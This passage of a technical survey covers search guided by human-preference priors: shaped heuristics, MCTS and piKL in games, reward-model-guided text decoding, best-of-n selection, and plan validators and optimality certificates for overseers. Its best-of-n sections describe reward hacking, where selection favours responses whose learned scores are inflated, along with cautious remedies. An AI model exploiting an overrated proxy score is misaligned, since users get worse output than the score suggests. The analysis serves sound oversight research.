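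2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ)

ε is the largest difference between a state's leaf score and its true value, so it includes any preference in the score. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198ε for one step of lookahead, 18.9ε for ten steps, 1.15ε for a hundred and 0.013ε for five hundred.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, calculate how long the horizon must be for the best policy to stay the best. Their result is for learners whose attempts end after H steps, which leaves the same term γᴴL(s_H) in the total. If rewards lie between 0 and R per step and potentials between 0 and M, it is enough that

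γᴴ × (M + R/(1 − γ)) < the gap in value between the best and second-best policies

With γ = 0.99, R = 1, M = 100 and a gap of 1, this requires a horizon of 528 steps. Making the preference ten times as strong (M = 1,000) raises the horizon to 697 steps, and reducing the gap to 0.1 with the original preference raises it to 757. The required horizon grows slowly with the strength of the preference, but an overseer would need to know the gap to calculate it, and would normally have to solve the problem first to find the gap.

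Without discounting, as on the small map, the leaf score keeps its full weight at any depth. Canonaco and colleagues prove that in tasks with a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the horizon. This result applies to the small map with two steps of lookahead, where every path ends at the goal. It doesn't cover comparisons with policies that fail to reach the goal within the horizon.

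That gap in the theorem matters in practice, because a bonus that was harmless for A* can keep a planner with limited lookahead from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot is at B and can either wait there at a cost of 1 or step to the goal at a cost of 7. Someone likes B, so the designer lowers its heuristic value from 6 to 6 − b. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, waiting for all H steps has an estimated total cost of H + 6 − b, while going straight to the goal costs 7. The planner waits whenever b is greater than H − 1, and since it faces the same comparison after every step, it waits forever. With b = 10, a robot that looks ten steps ahead never leaves B, although the goal is one step away.

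Looking further ahead can also make a planner's decision worse before making it better. Suppose the second step of each route on the small map has a halfway point, M after A and N after B. M is 3 from A and 3 from the goal, and N is 3 from B and 4 from the goal. The original heuristic is 3 at both points, and the only preference is a penalty of 1.5 on M.

| Lookahead | Total through A | Total through B | Cost paid |
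| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 12 |
| 3 steps | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The penalty decides the route only when the planner looks ahead two steps. With one step, the search doesn't reach the penalty, and with three, it covers both routes completely. Full A* with the same numbers returns the plan of cost 10.

Deeper search can lead to worse decisions even when the heuristic contains no human preference. Researchers discovered this in some artificial games in the 1980s and called it *lookahead pathology*. It is uncommon in real games but occurs in parts of chess, and researchers have also observed it in single-agent problems. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) shows that UCT is susceptible too. The paper proves that more search can make UCT's choices worse, even with a perfect heuristic,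 in games where every move but one loses at each critical point.

Their proof requires a very large exploration bonus. For a search of 100 positions, the constant that scales this bonus must be at least about 330, whereas Sorg and colleagues used 1. We can therefore conclude little about ordinary settings from the theorem alone, but Nguyen and Ramanujan also found pathology in experiments on a range of their artificial games.

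Enough computation would still solve the problem in principle, since UCT finds the best action in the limit if its search can reach the end of the game. But in the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

The choice of potential also affects how much lookahead a planner needs. Rewards with the same best policies can require different planning depths, and *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) looks for the potential that minimizes a bound on this depth. A designer who chooses the potential to express a person's preference may end up with one that requires a deeper search than the original heuristic did.

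## Game search tied to human moves

UCT, the sampling method from the lookahead experiments, at first gives all legal moves the same chance. In Go, where a player can have 361 legal moves, a search limited to a hundred samples would end before trying each move once. Most strong game programs therefore start from a *prior*, in which a neural network assigns a probability to each legal move. If the network learned from games between people, the prior is a preference for human moves, and the program explores the branches with those moves first.

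The numbers in this section are values to maximise, such as the chance of winning, and not costs to minimise.

### How the prior guides the search

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of positions by sampling lines of play. The version in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, repeats these steps:

1. Start at the current position. At each position, follow the move a with the highest score
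   Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate its value with a network.
3. Use that estimate to update the averages and counts for every move on the path.

Here τ(a) is the prior probability of the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it from this position, N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, Q(a) is the average value found so far below the move, and c is a constant. When the search budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits or picks one at random with probability proportional to its visits.

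The second term of the score is a bonus for moves that people often play. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, so Q(a) gradually dominates the score. But the search can take a long time to first try a very unusual move. An untried move has no average, so the program gives it a stand-in value, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. If the stand-in is 0.1 below the leading move's value, c is 2, and people play the untried move once in 10,000 times, the search must visit the position at least 250,000 times before it tries that move.

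### The penalty behind the visit counts

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that this search approximately solves an optimisation problem. Let π be a policy, here a probability for each move. The search's share of visits for each move tracks the policy that maximises

(average of Q under π) − λ × KL(τ‖π), where λ = c√N / (number of legal moves + N)

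KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL(τ‖π) is the sum of τ(a) × log(τ(a)/π(a)) over all moves, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. The second term therefore penalizes differing from the prior, with weight λ.

The proof is short. The policy that solves this problem gives each move a target share π(a) for which

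Q(a) + λ × τ(a)/π(a) = α

with the same number α for every move. The score in step 1 equals the left-hand side with the actual share of visits in place of the target, if we count one extra visit per move. A move with less than its target share therefore scores above α, and a move with more scores below it. Since the search always follows the highest score, it never picks a move that is already above its target. If the targets stayed fixed, the largest gap between an actual share and its target would shrink in proportion to 1/N. In a real search the targets shift as the Q estimates change. Grill and colleagues also assume that the prior gives every move a probability above zero.

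The same equation limits how much value the target policy can lose because of the prior. Multiplying the equation by π(a) and summing over all moves shows that the average of Q under the target policy is α − λ. For the best move a*, the equation implies α ≥ Q(a*), because the other term can't be negative. The target policy's average value is therefore at most λ below the value of the best move.

With 30 legal moves and c = 2, λ is 0.18 after 50 visits, 0.07 after 800 and 0.002 after a million. On a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the prior can lower the expected result noticeably in a short search but hardly at all in a very long one. In any finite search it acts partly as an objective, much as a leaf score does, but its weight falls as the search gets longer.

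### piKL sets the weight directly

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, made the penalty explicit. Their method, piKL, uses a fixed λ and looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of Q under π) − λ × KL(π‖τ)

where τ is a policy trained to imitate people. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing, which requires Q(a) − λ × log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every move. It follows that

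π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Two guarantees come from comparing π with simpler policies. Playing exactly like the human model incurs no penalty. Since π scores at least as well, its penalty can't exceed the value it gains over the human model, and that gain is at most the range of Q. So

KL(π‖τ) ≤ (highest Q − lowest Q) / λ

This comparison also shows that π never has a lower average value than the human policy. Always playing the best move a*, on the other hand, incurs a penalty of λ × log(1/τ(a*)). Since π again scores at least as well,

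average of Q under π ≥ Q(a*) − λ × log(1/τ(a*))

Both limits refer to the Q values that the program computed. If those are wrong, π can lose more than the formula allows.

Suppose a chess player can recapture a piece, make a quiet move or sacrifice the queen. Q is the estimated chance of winning.

| Move | Human policy τ | Q | piKL with λ = 0.2 | piKL with λ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
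| Recapture | 60% | 0.5 | 47% | 8% |
| Quiet move | 39% | 0.6 | 50% | 38% |
| Sacrifice | 1% | 0.8 | 3% | 54% |
| Average chance of winning | 0.54 | | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The sacrifice is worth 0.3 more than the recapture. With λ = 0.2, this difference multiplies the odds of the sacrifice relative to the recapture by e^1.5, or about 4.5. With λ = 0.05, the factor is e^6, or about 400. The second guarantee allows a loss of 0.23 at λ = 0.05, where the actual loss is 0.10. At λ = 0.2 it allows a loss of 0.92, which is no use to an overseer because it exceeds the whole range of Q.

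Tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(τ‖π), which affects how it treats rare moves. This mainly penalises a policy for giving up moves that people play often, while piKL's KL(π‖τ) penalises it for playing moves that people hardly ever play. With the same three moves, tree search's target share for the sacrifice is 24% at λ = 0.2 and 80% at λ = 0.05. Jacob and colleagues chose their direction because it simplified the theory and implementation, and they report that the exact form mattered little in their experiments.

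### A move with zero probability

If the human model gives the sacrifice a probability of zero, piKL never plays it, because zero times exp(Q/λ) is zero for any Q. As λ falls, the policy approaches the quiet move, which has a value of 0.6 instead of the sacrifice's 0.8. The second guarantee doesn't help, since log(1/0) is infinite.

Tree search can also exclude a move with zero probability. The move's bonus is zero, so its score is just its stand-in value, which Jacob and colleagues set to the average value of the moves already tried. At least one of those moves has a Q no lower than that average, plus a positive bonus, so it scores higher. Once the search has tried any move, it therefore never selects the one with zero probability.

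Neural networks of this kind rarely output an exact zero, but many programs prune the search by considering only the moves to which the human model assigns the highest probabilities. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' program samples at most 30 candidate actions per player from the human model. A designer can avoid the problem by giving every legal move a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.001, the loss is at most 6.9 × λ, however unusual the best move is.

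### Simultaneous moves and the regret theorem

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and reveal their orders at the same time. An action's value depends on what the others choose, so it has no single Q to put into the formula. For such games, Jacob and colleagues developed *piKL-hedge*, which simulates the same turn many times. In each repetition, every simulated player draws an action from a policy that approaches τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's average value against the actions the others have drawn so far. The program then uses the average of these policies.

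The paper's theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between what a player earned over T repetitions and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. Earnings here include the penalty for leaving the human policy. The regret is at most

log m / η + [3e(1 + log T) / (λη)] × (D + λβ + λ√m)

where m is the number of actions, D is the range of the rewards, β is log(1/τ) for the least likely action and η is the algorithm's step size. The theorem assumes:

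- a game with a single round and finitely many actions
- rewards within a known range
- a constant step size between 0 and 1/(λβ + 2D)
- a human policy that gives every action a probability above zero, so that β is finite

It assumes nothing about how the opponents play. Because the limit grows only with log T, the regret per repetition approaches zero.

In the long run, the average policy's divergence from the human policy is at most D/λ, the same form as the limit for a single player. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the policies also converge to within λβ of a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. This margin is 0.009 when λ = 0.001 and the least likely action has a probability of one in 10,000.

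More computation does not remove this error, because λ stays fixed. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes the same effect in related algorithms. A fixed penalty changes the equilibrium of the game. In some settings, gradually reducing the penalty or letting the reference policy slowly follow the computed one leads back to an equilibrium of the original game. The single-round assumption is also restrictive. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) defines the penalty for games with many rounds by applying it at every step.

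The Diplomacy program does not quite meet the conditions. Its step size shrinks over time, and its rewards are a network's estimates of the position one turn ahead. The equilibrium result doesn't cover seven players either.

### Strength and human likeness in four games

For chess, Jacob and colleagues took their priors from Maia, a set of networks that predict the moves of players at particular ratings on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained a network on professional games. They ran tree search with 50 samples per move and measured how often its first choice matched the human move. They also ran 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it. A smaller c means a weaker pull towards the prior.

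| c | Chess: moves matched (rating 1900) | Chess: games won | Go: moves matched | Go: games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

Down to c = 1, search made the programs much stronger, and they matched slightly more human moves than the networks alone. They matched fewer only at c = 0.5. Search probably helps because good players also calculate ahead, which a network that only imitates them does poorly. Consistent with this, search raised the match rate by at most 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100. For players rated 1900, it raised the rate by 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. However, pursuing the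 objective alone does not reliably produce human moves. Versions of KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing itself, matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

The share of matched moves directly measures how predictable a planner's plans are to an observer who expects human play. In these results, the planner became both stronger and more predictable to that observer.

In Diplomacy without messages between players, the researchers ran one copy of their program against six copies of the imitation network. An even share of the score would be 14.3%. With λ = 0.1, the program scored 21.1% and predicted human orders about as well as the network. With λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, while the same search with no penalty scored 46.5% and predicted human orders less well. The human policy probably helped because the simulated opponents also stay close to it, which makes them more like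 the real opponents. Against a mixed pool of programs, the program scored 32.9%, slightly more than the 31.3% scored by the best search without a penalty.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Jacob and colleagues trained the human policy on about 236,000 online games and then had two copies of each program play together.

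| λ | Human moves predicted | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Human policy alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

Each program assumes that its partner follows the human policy without search. With no penalty for departing from that policy (λ = 0), both programs stray far from it, so the assumption is wrong. A moderate penalty keeps the assumption roughly true, and the pair scores higher. The preference for human moves serves the objective here because cooperation depends on both players interpreting hints the same way.

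The values of λ are much higher in Hanabi than in Diplomacy because Hanabi rewards range up to 25 points. A λ that an overseer approved for one game therefore can't be used in another without rescaling.

### Playing Hanabi with people

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested whether this helps real partners. They used piKL with several values of λ to imitate players of different skill. They then trained a partner for those imitations, with a small penalty for unusual moves, and added piKL search during play to catch serious mistakes. The baseline program was trained to partner a plain imitation of people, with no penalty for unusual moves.

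In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability each played with the new program, the baseline and a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.2 points with the new program, 16.7 with the baseline and 14.5 with the expert. The difference between the two programs was well within the margin of error. The 14 people who called themselves experts did best with another expert, averaging 23.1 points, versus 19.3 with the new program.

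In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the new program and 21.2 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 31.9% of games versus 22.5% (p = 0.058). Neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three parts separately, so the study can't show how much the search contributed.

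### Newer models of human play

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) present Allie, a program that learns its prior and position values from human games. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each move and searches in proportion to that time, with about 50 samples on average. Under the formula of Grill and colleagues, a larger search budget lowers λ once the visits outnumber the legal moves, so Allie relies least on the prior where a person would think longest.

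Zhang and colleagues tested Maia and several versions of Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. Allie with variable search played within 49 rating points of its opponents on average, compared with 80 for a fixed amount of search and 127 for none. Against players rated 2500, it performed at 2528 with variable search and at 2136 without search. It matched human moves about equally often with search (55.9%) and without it (55.7%), so two versions with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in strength.

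*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates the human model from the search. A newer Maia network proposes its 16 most likely moves, the chess engine Stockfish evaluates them, and a small third network learns from human games how far to adjust the probabilities. The method has no fixed λ, and no theorem limits how much value the result can lose, because the third network is trained to predict human moves rather than to win. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy in predicting the human's move rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The 16 proposed moves left out the human's choice in only 0.3% of positions at that level.

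Below a rating of 2800, the improvement in blitz was under 1%. But Stockfish had not evaluated those positions, so this doesn't show that search is useless at those ratings. Carlson's Go experiment is a fairer test because it compares models with and without search on the same games. Search improved the predictions for professionals by about 2% and made almost no difference for amateurs. The effect was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and 2025, which suggests the effect does not come from players memorising computer moves.

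Other recent work applies the penalty during training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains simulated drivers by letting them practise with each other, and penalises them for departing from a policy copied from human driving. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game program that learns with related penalties and needs no tree search. An overseer can make piKL play less like a person by lowering λ before the next move. If the penalty acts only during training, the overseer has to retrain the program to make the same change.

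## Language-model search guided by learned human preferences

In chess and Go, the human prior influenced which moves the program examined, but the rules still determined who won. Programs that write text often have no comparable rules for judging the result. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. To steer it towards text people like, developers often use a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's judgements to score responses. As in the games, higher scores are better.

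### Decoding as search

*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation as a search problem. A state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt. An action adds one of about 30,000 tokens, and a goal is any text that ends with the end-of-text marker. In multi-step reasoning, a state is usually a partial chain of reasoning, and an action adds one step.

DeAL chooses each token as follows:

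1. The language model proposes its k most likely next tokens.
2. For each of them, it writes up to l further tokens, always taking the most likely one.
3. A scoring function h rates each of these longer texts.
4. DeAL keeps the token with the highest value of log P(text so far) + λ × h(longer text), and returns to step 1.

The lookahead in step 2 helps because many preferences are hard to judge from half a sentence. The first term in step 4 corresponds to g. If g is the sum of −log probability over the tokens, the most probable text has the lowest g. The second term is a preference score h with weight λ. Suppose the user wants a certain keyword, and h is 1 for texts that contain it and 0 for others. A token with probability 0.6 leads to a text without the keyword, and one with probability 0.1 leads to a text with it. The log probabilities are −0.51 and −2.30, so DeAL picks the less likely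 token if λ is above 1.79.

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues describe DeAL as A*, but in their experiments it commits to one token at a time and never backtracks. It is closer to a planner with limited lookahead, whose heuristic acts as part of the objective. It is also slow, because with k = 10 and l = 32 the model generates up to 320 extra tokens for each one it keeps. With these settings, the share of sentences that contained all the required keywords rose from 62% to 80% for one model and from 30% to 51% for a weaker one.

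The researchers then used reward models trained on human judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Human annotators rated the resulting answers from a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Reward model | Harmless answers to malicious questions | Helpful answers to requests for help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 33% |
| Harmlessness | 100% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | 20% | 77% |
| Both | 100% | 67% |

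Each single-purpose reward model improved the quality it measured and worsened the other. Using the harmlessness model to guide the writing had a much stronger effect than using it only to pick among finished answers. When it only picked among finished answers, 40% of the answers to malicious questions were harmless.

### Which guarantees carry over

Soundness holds but means little here, because the goal test only checks that the text has ended. Completeness usually fails because the search discards states. DeAL, for example, drops every token outside the top k. In one experiment, DeAL's search was meant to keep summaries to ten words or fewer. When the prompt didn't mention the limit, the top five options often included no good short summary, and one model met the limit in 44% of cases, compared with 73% when the prompt also stated it.

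*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at each step but still permanently discards the rest. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions. At each reasoning step, the beam search generated eight candidates for every one it kept, and scores from a learned *verifier* determined which to keep. One kind of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. Neither was trained to predict human preferences, but the search used their scores as it would use a preference model's. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was correct.

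With one finished solution per problem, beam search with the step-by-step verifier had a solve rate on school maths problems over 20 percentage points higher than sampling. With 32 solutions per problem, its solve rate was about 5 points lower than sampling's. On harder competition problems, beam search with the other verifier scored about 20 points lower than sampling. In 77% to 89% of that verifier's failures, the search had generated at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but then discarded every such solution.

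A suboptimality bound would require an optimistic estimate, one that never falls below the best score a partial text could still achieve. Such an estimate is easy to find when the score is probability alone, because adding tokens can never make a text more probable. For a learned preference, often the only safe estimate is the maximum score, which gives the search no guidance. Reward models are also unreliable on unfinished text. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that the score for the first third of a response had little correlation with the score for the whole. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that add a learned heuristic h to a measure of progress g. Using g + h does not by itself give a bound, because a learned h can still underestimate the score a good text could achieve.

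Small errors can also build up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the user wants any text without *c*. Suppose the guide overrates every text that ends in *a* by 10%. The program then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This adds about two *a*'s to a text of 100 letters, which is within normal variation, but 238 to a text of 10,000 letters, which is nearly five standard deviations. At that length, the program hardly ever produces a typical text of the kind the user wanted.

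One remedy for a guide that misjudges partial texts is to let the program erase tokens as well as add them, at random but with probabilities that depend on the guide. If the program runs for long enough, complete texts appear in the right proportions, provided the scores for complete texts are correct.

### Tasks with an independent checker

Some tasks have a test that does not depend on the guide, such as a proof checker for mathematics or unit tests for code. If the program returns only text that passes the test, soundness relative to that test holds for any guide, just as A* is sound with any heuristic. The test can still be inadequate, since unit tests can miss a bug and a proof checker can accept a correct proof of a statement other than the one the user meant.

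A checker also allows a form of completeness. If each independent sample from the model has a 1% chance of passing, the probability that 500 samples all fail is 0.7%, and it approaches zero as sampling continues. A guide that discards texts can remove this guarantee, but a designer can restore it by leaving every second attempt unguided. Of 500 attempts, 250 are then unguided, and the probability that they all fail is 8%, however bad the guide is. Random exploration protects a planner from a misleading heuristic in the same way.

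Wei and colleagues conclude that search works best on tasks where the final result can be checked reliably. They cite gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming over always taking the most likely token. Gains are usually marginal for open-ended writing, which has no such check, and search with a poor reward model can make results worse.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to search with a reward model is *best-of-n*: sample n complete responses independently, score them all and return the one with the highest score. The amount of computation is easy to predict because n is fixed in advance. Without a separate checker, however, the reward model that selects the response is also the only check on its quality.

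For any reward model, the probability that best-of-n returns a given kind of response is at most n × q, where q is the probability that the base model produces that kind of response in a single sample. This guarantee holds because best-of-n can only return one of its n samples. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 responses, best-of-64 returns a faulty response at most 0.64% of the time, even if the reward model always scores faulty responses highest.

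A second limit concerns the whole distribution of responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking responses by score. If u is the share of the base model's output that scores no higher than a given response, best-of-n makes that response about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under the base model. For the best of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm of that ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n. If one response covers a range of ranks, the divergence can only be smaller.

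*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper limit, although earlier papers used it as an exact value. The proof assumes finitely many possible responses and no tied scores. The paper also shows that, judged by reward-model score, best-of-n beats a single sample from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win.

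| n | Limit on divergence | Limit on win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |

The true divergence can be much smaller than the formula gives. If a model has only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

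These results limit how far best-of-n moves from the base model, but they do not show that people will prefer the result.

### When more samples make the result worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how well best-of-n does by the true reward, which the program cannot see. Their result depends on two quantities. The first, ε², is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. The second, C, measures how much more often an ideal policy would give its responses than the base model does, averaged over the ideal policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy's expected reward by at most about

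C × log(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²)

The formula leaves out constant factors and requires n to be at least a constant times C × log(1/ε). The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely, including those that the reward model badly overrates. The mean squared error can therefore rise to n × ε². With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the limits are:

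| n | First term | Second term | Limit on the shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10,000 samples the limit is uninformative, because the shortfall can't exceed 1. The researchers also construct cases where the shortfall grows like the second term, apart from logarithmic factors. More samples can therefore make the result worse, even if the reward model is accurate on average.

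The limit is lower if the ideal policy never gives any response more than C times as often as the base model does. The first term then becomes e^(−n/C), and in the same example the limit falls to about 0.08 at 46 samples. The condition holds, for instance, when every answer is either right or wrong and a tenth of the base model's answers are right. Too many samples can still make the result worse.

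The researchers propose a cautious alternative, InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Sample n responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t)/β over all the responses is 1. The designer sets β, and a larger β means more caution.
3. Go through a set of samples in order, accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, score − t), and return the first accepted one. If the program accepts none, return one more random sample.

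A response with an inflated score gets only limited extra weight, and that limit depends on β and not on n. Once n is large enough, the shortfall is at most about

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

In the example, the best choice of β is 0.003, which gives a limit of about 0.09 with roughly 3,300 samples. Further samples don't raise the limit. Choosing this β requires knowing C and ε, and an overseer usually doesn't know them. A penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the one in piKL, can fail to achieve the best version of this guarantee no matter how the penalty is weighted.

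### Measuring true quality

To test this, researchers use tasks with known answers, hide the answers from the program and increase n. Huang, Block and colleagues used n = 8,192. In their tests, a better reward model helped more than a better selection rule. With OASST, the smallest of their four reward models, best-of-n made a small language model 5.6% less accurate on school maths problems than it was without selection, while the cautious method made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, and the researchers reported the cautious method's results at its best β.

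Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also used OASST, with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 samples. Their remedy penalizes unusual responses. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the response's score.

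| Task | Best-of-n, highest accuracy | Best-of-n at n = 512 | With penalty at n = 512 | Penalty alone at n = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition maths | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked better than using the reward model's score. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the response the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

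Other tests suggest that such failures are less common. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the average true quality of best-of-n depends only on Q(u), the average quality of responses at each score rank u:

average true quality = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, this formula puts more weight on the highest scores. With 64 samples, about half the weight falls on the top 1%. More samples can therefore make the result worse only if quality falls somewhere as scores rise. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. With normally distributed errors, more samples never lower quality. If extreme errors are common enough, quality eventually falls back to the base model's average. If errors are larger for bad responses, quality can fall below that average even when the errors are normally distributed.

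Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average. The six exceptions were all in code generation, where using one of the reward models to choose from 32 samples produced correct programs 17 percentage points less often than taking a single random sample. An overseer can often avoid this by checking programs directly with unit tests.

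Open-ended text has no answer key, so some researchers use a second reward model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on choosing from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard model scored its choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the judge scored the standard model's choices lowest. Because the judge was also a learned model, this is weaker evidence than human ratings or correct answers.

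*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, helped only modestly. No setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of error.

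An overseer can also limit n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, true quality has at most one peak as n grows. Its method, HedgeTune, finds that peak but needs a sample of responses with known true rewards. Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half of their labelled data and tested it on the other half, which raised accuracy for the six problem combinations by 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. They also prove that no finite set of labelled responses can guarantee that quality keeps rising beyond the size of the set, so a test with 32 responses per question cannot show that 512 samples are safe.

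## Checking and redirecting a planner without trusting its heuristic

An overseer often can't inspect a planner's heuristic, which may be a neural network or code that a language model wrote. But the overseer can still check the plan that the planner returns, and separate programs can do most of the checking. An overseer may also want to give the planner a new goal, which is harder if the heuristic was built for the old one.

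### Checking that a plan works

A *plan validator* starts in the initial state and applies the plan's actions one at a time, checking each action's preconditions and adding up the costs. It then tests whether the final state meets the goal. For the route S, B, G on the small map, it confirms both steps and reports a cost of 12. It needs neither the heuristic nor a record of the search. The usual validators are VAL and INVAL. In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich published a validator with machine-checked proofs.

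A validator can't determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. According to *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023), organizers of the International Planning Competition have dealt with this by computing lowest-cost plans in advance, with programs written for each domain, or by proving lower bounds by hand. Neither method is practical for a new task.

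Mugdan and colleagues instead use a *certifying algorithm*, which outputs a proof along with each answer. An independent program, the *verifier*, checks the proof. If a bug in the planner leads to a wrong answer, the verifier rejects the proof, so the overseer has to trust only the verifier.

### What a lower-bound certificate contains

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, introduce certificates that no plan costs less than some number B. Each certificate describes a property of pairs, where a pair is a state and the cost spent on reaching it. It also contains proofs of three statements:

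- The property holds for the start state at a cost of zero.
- If the property holds for a pair, it also holds for every pair that one more action leads to.
- The property holds for no goal state at a cost below B.

Suppose a plan cost less than B. The property would hold at the start and after every action, so it would hold for a goal state reached at a cost below B, which the third statement rules out.

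This table describes such a property for the small map, with B = 10.

| State | Costs at which the property holds |
| --- | --- |
| S | 0 or more |
| A | 4 or more |
| B | 4 or more |
| G | 10 or more |

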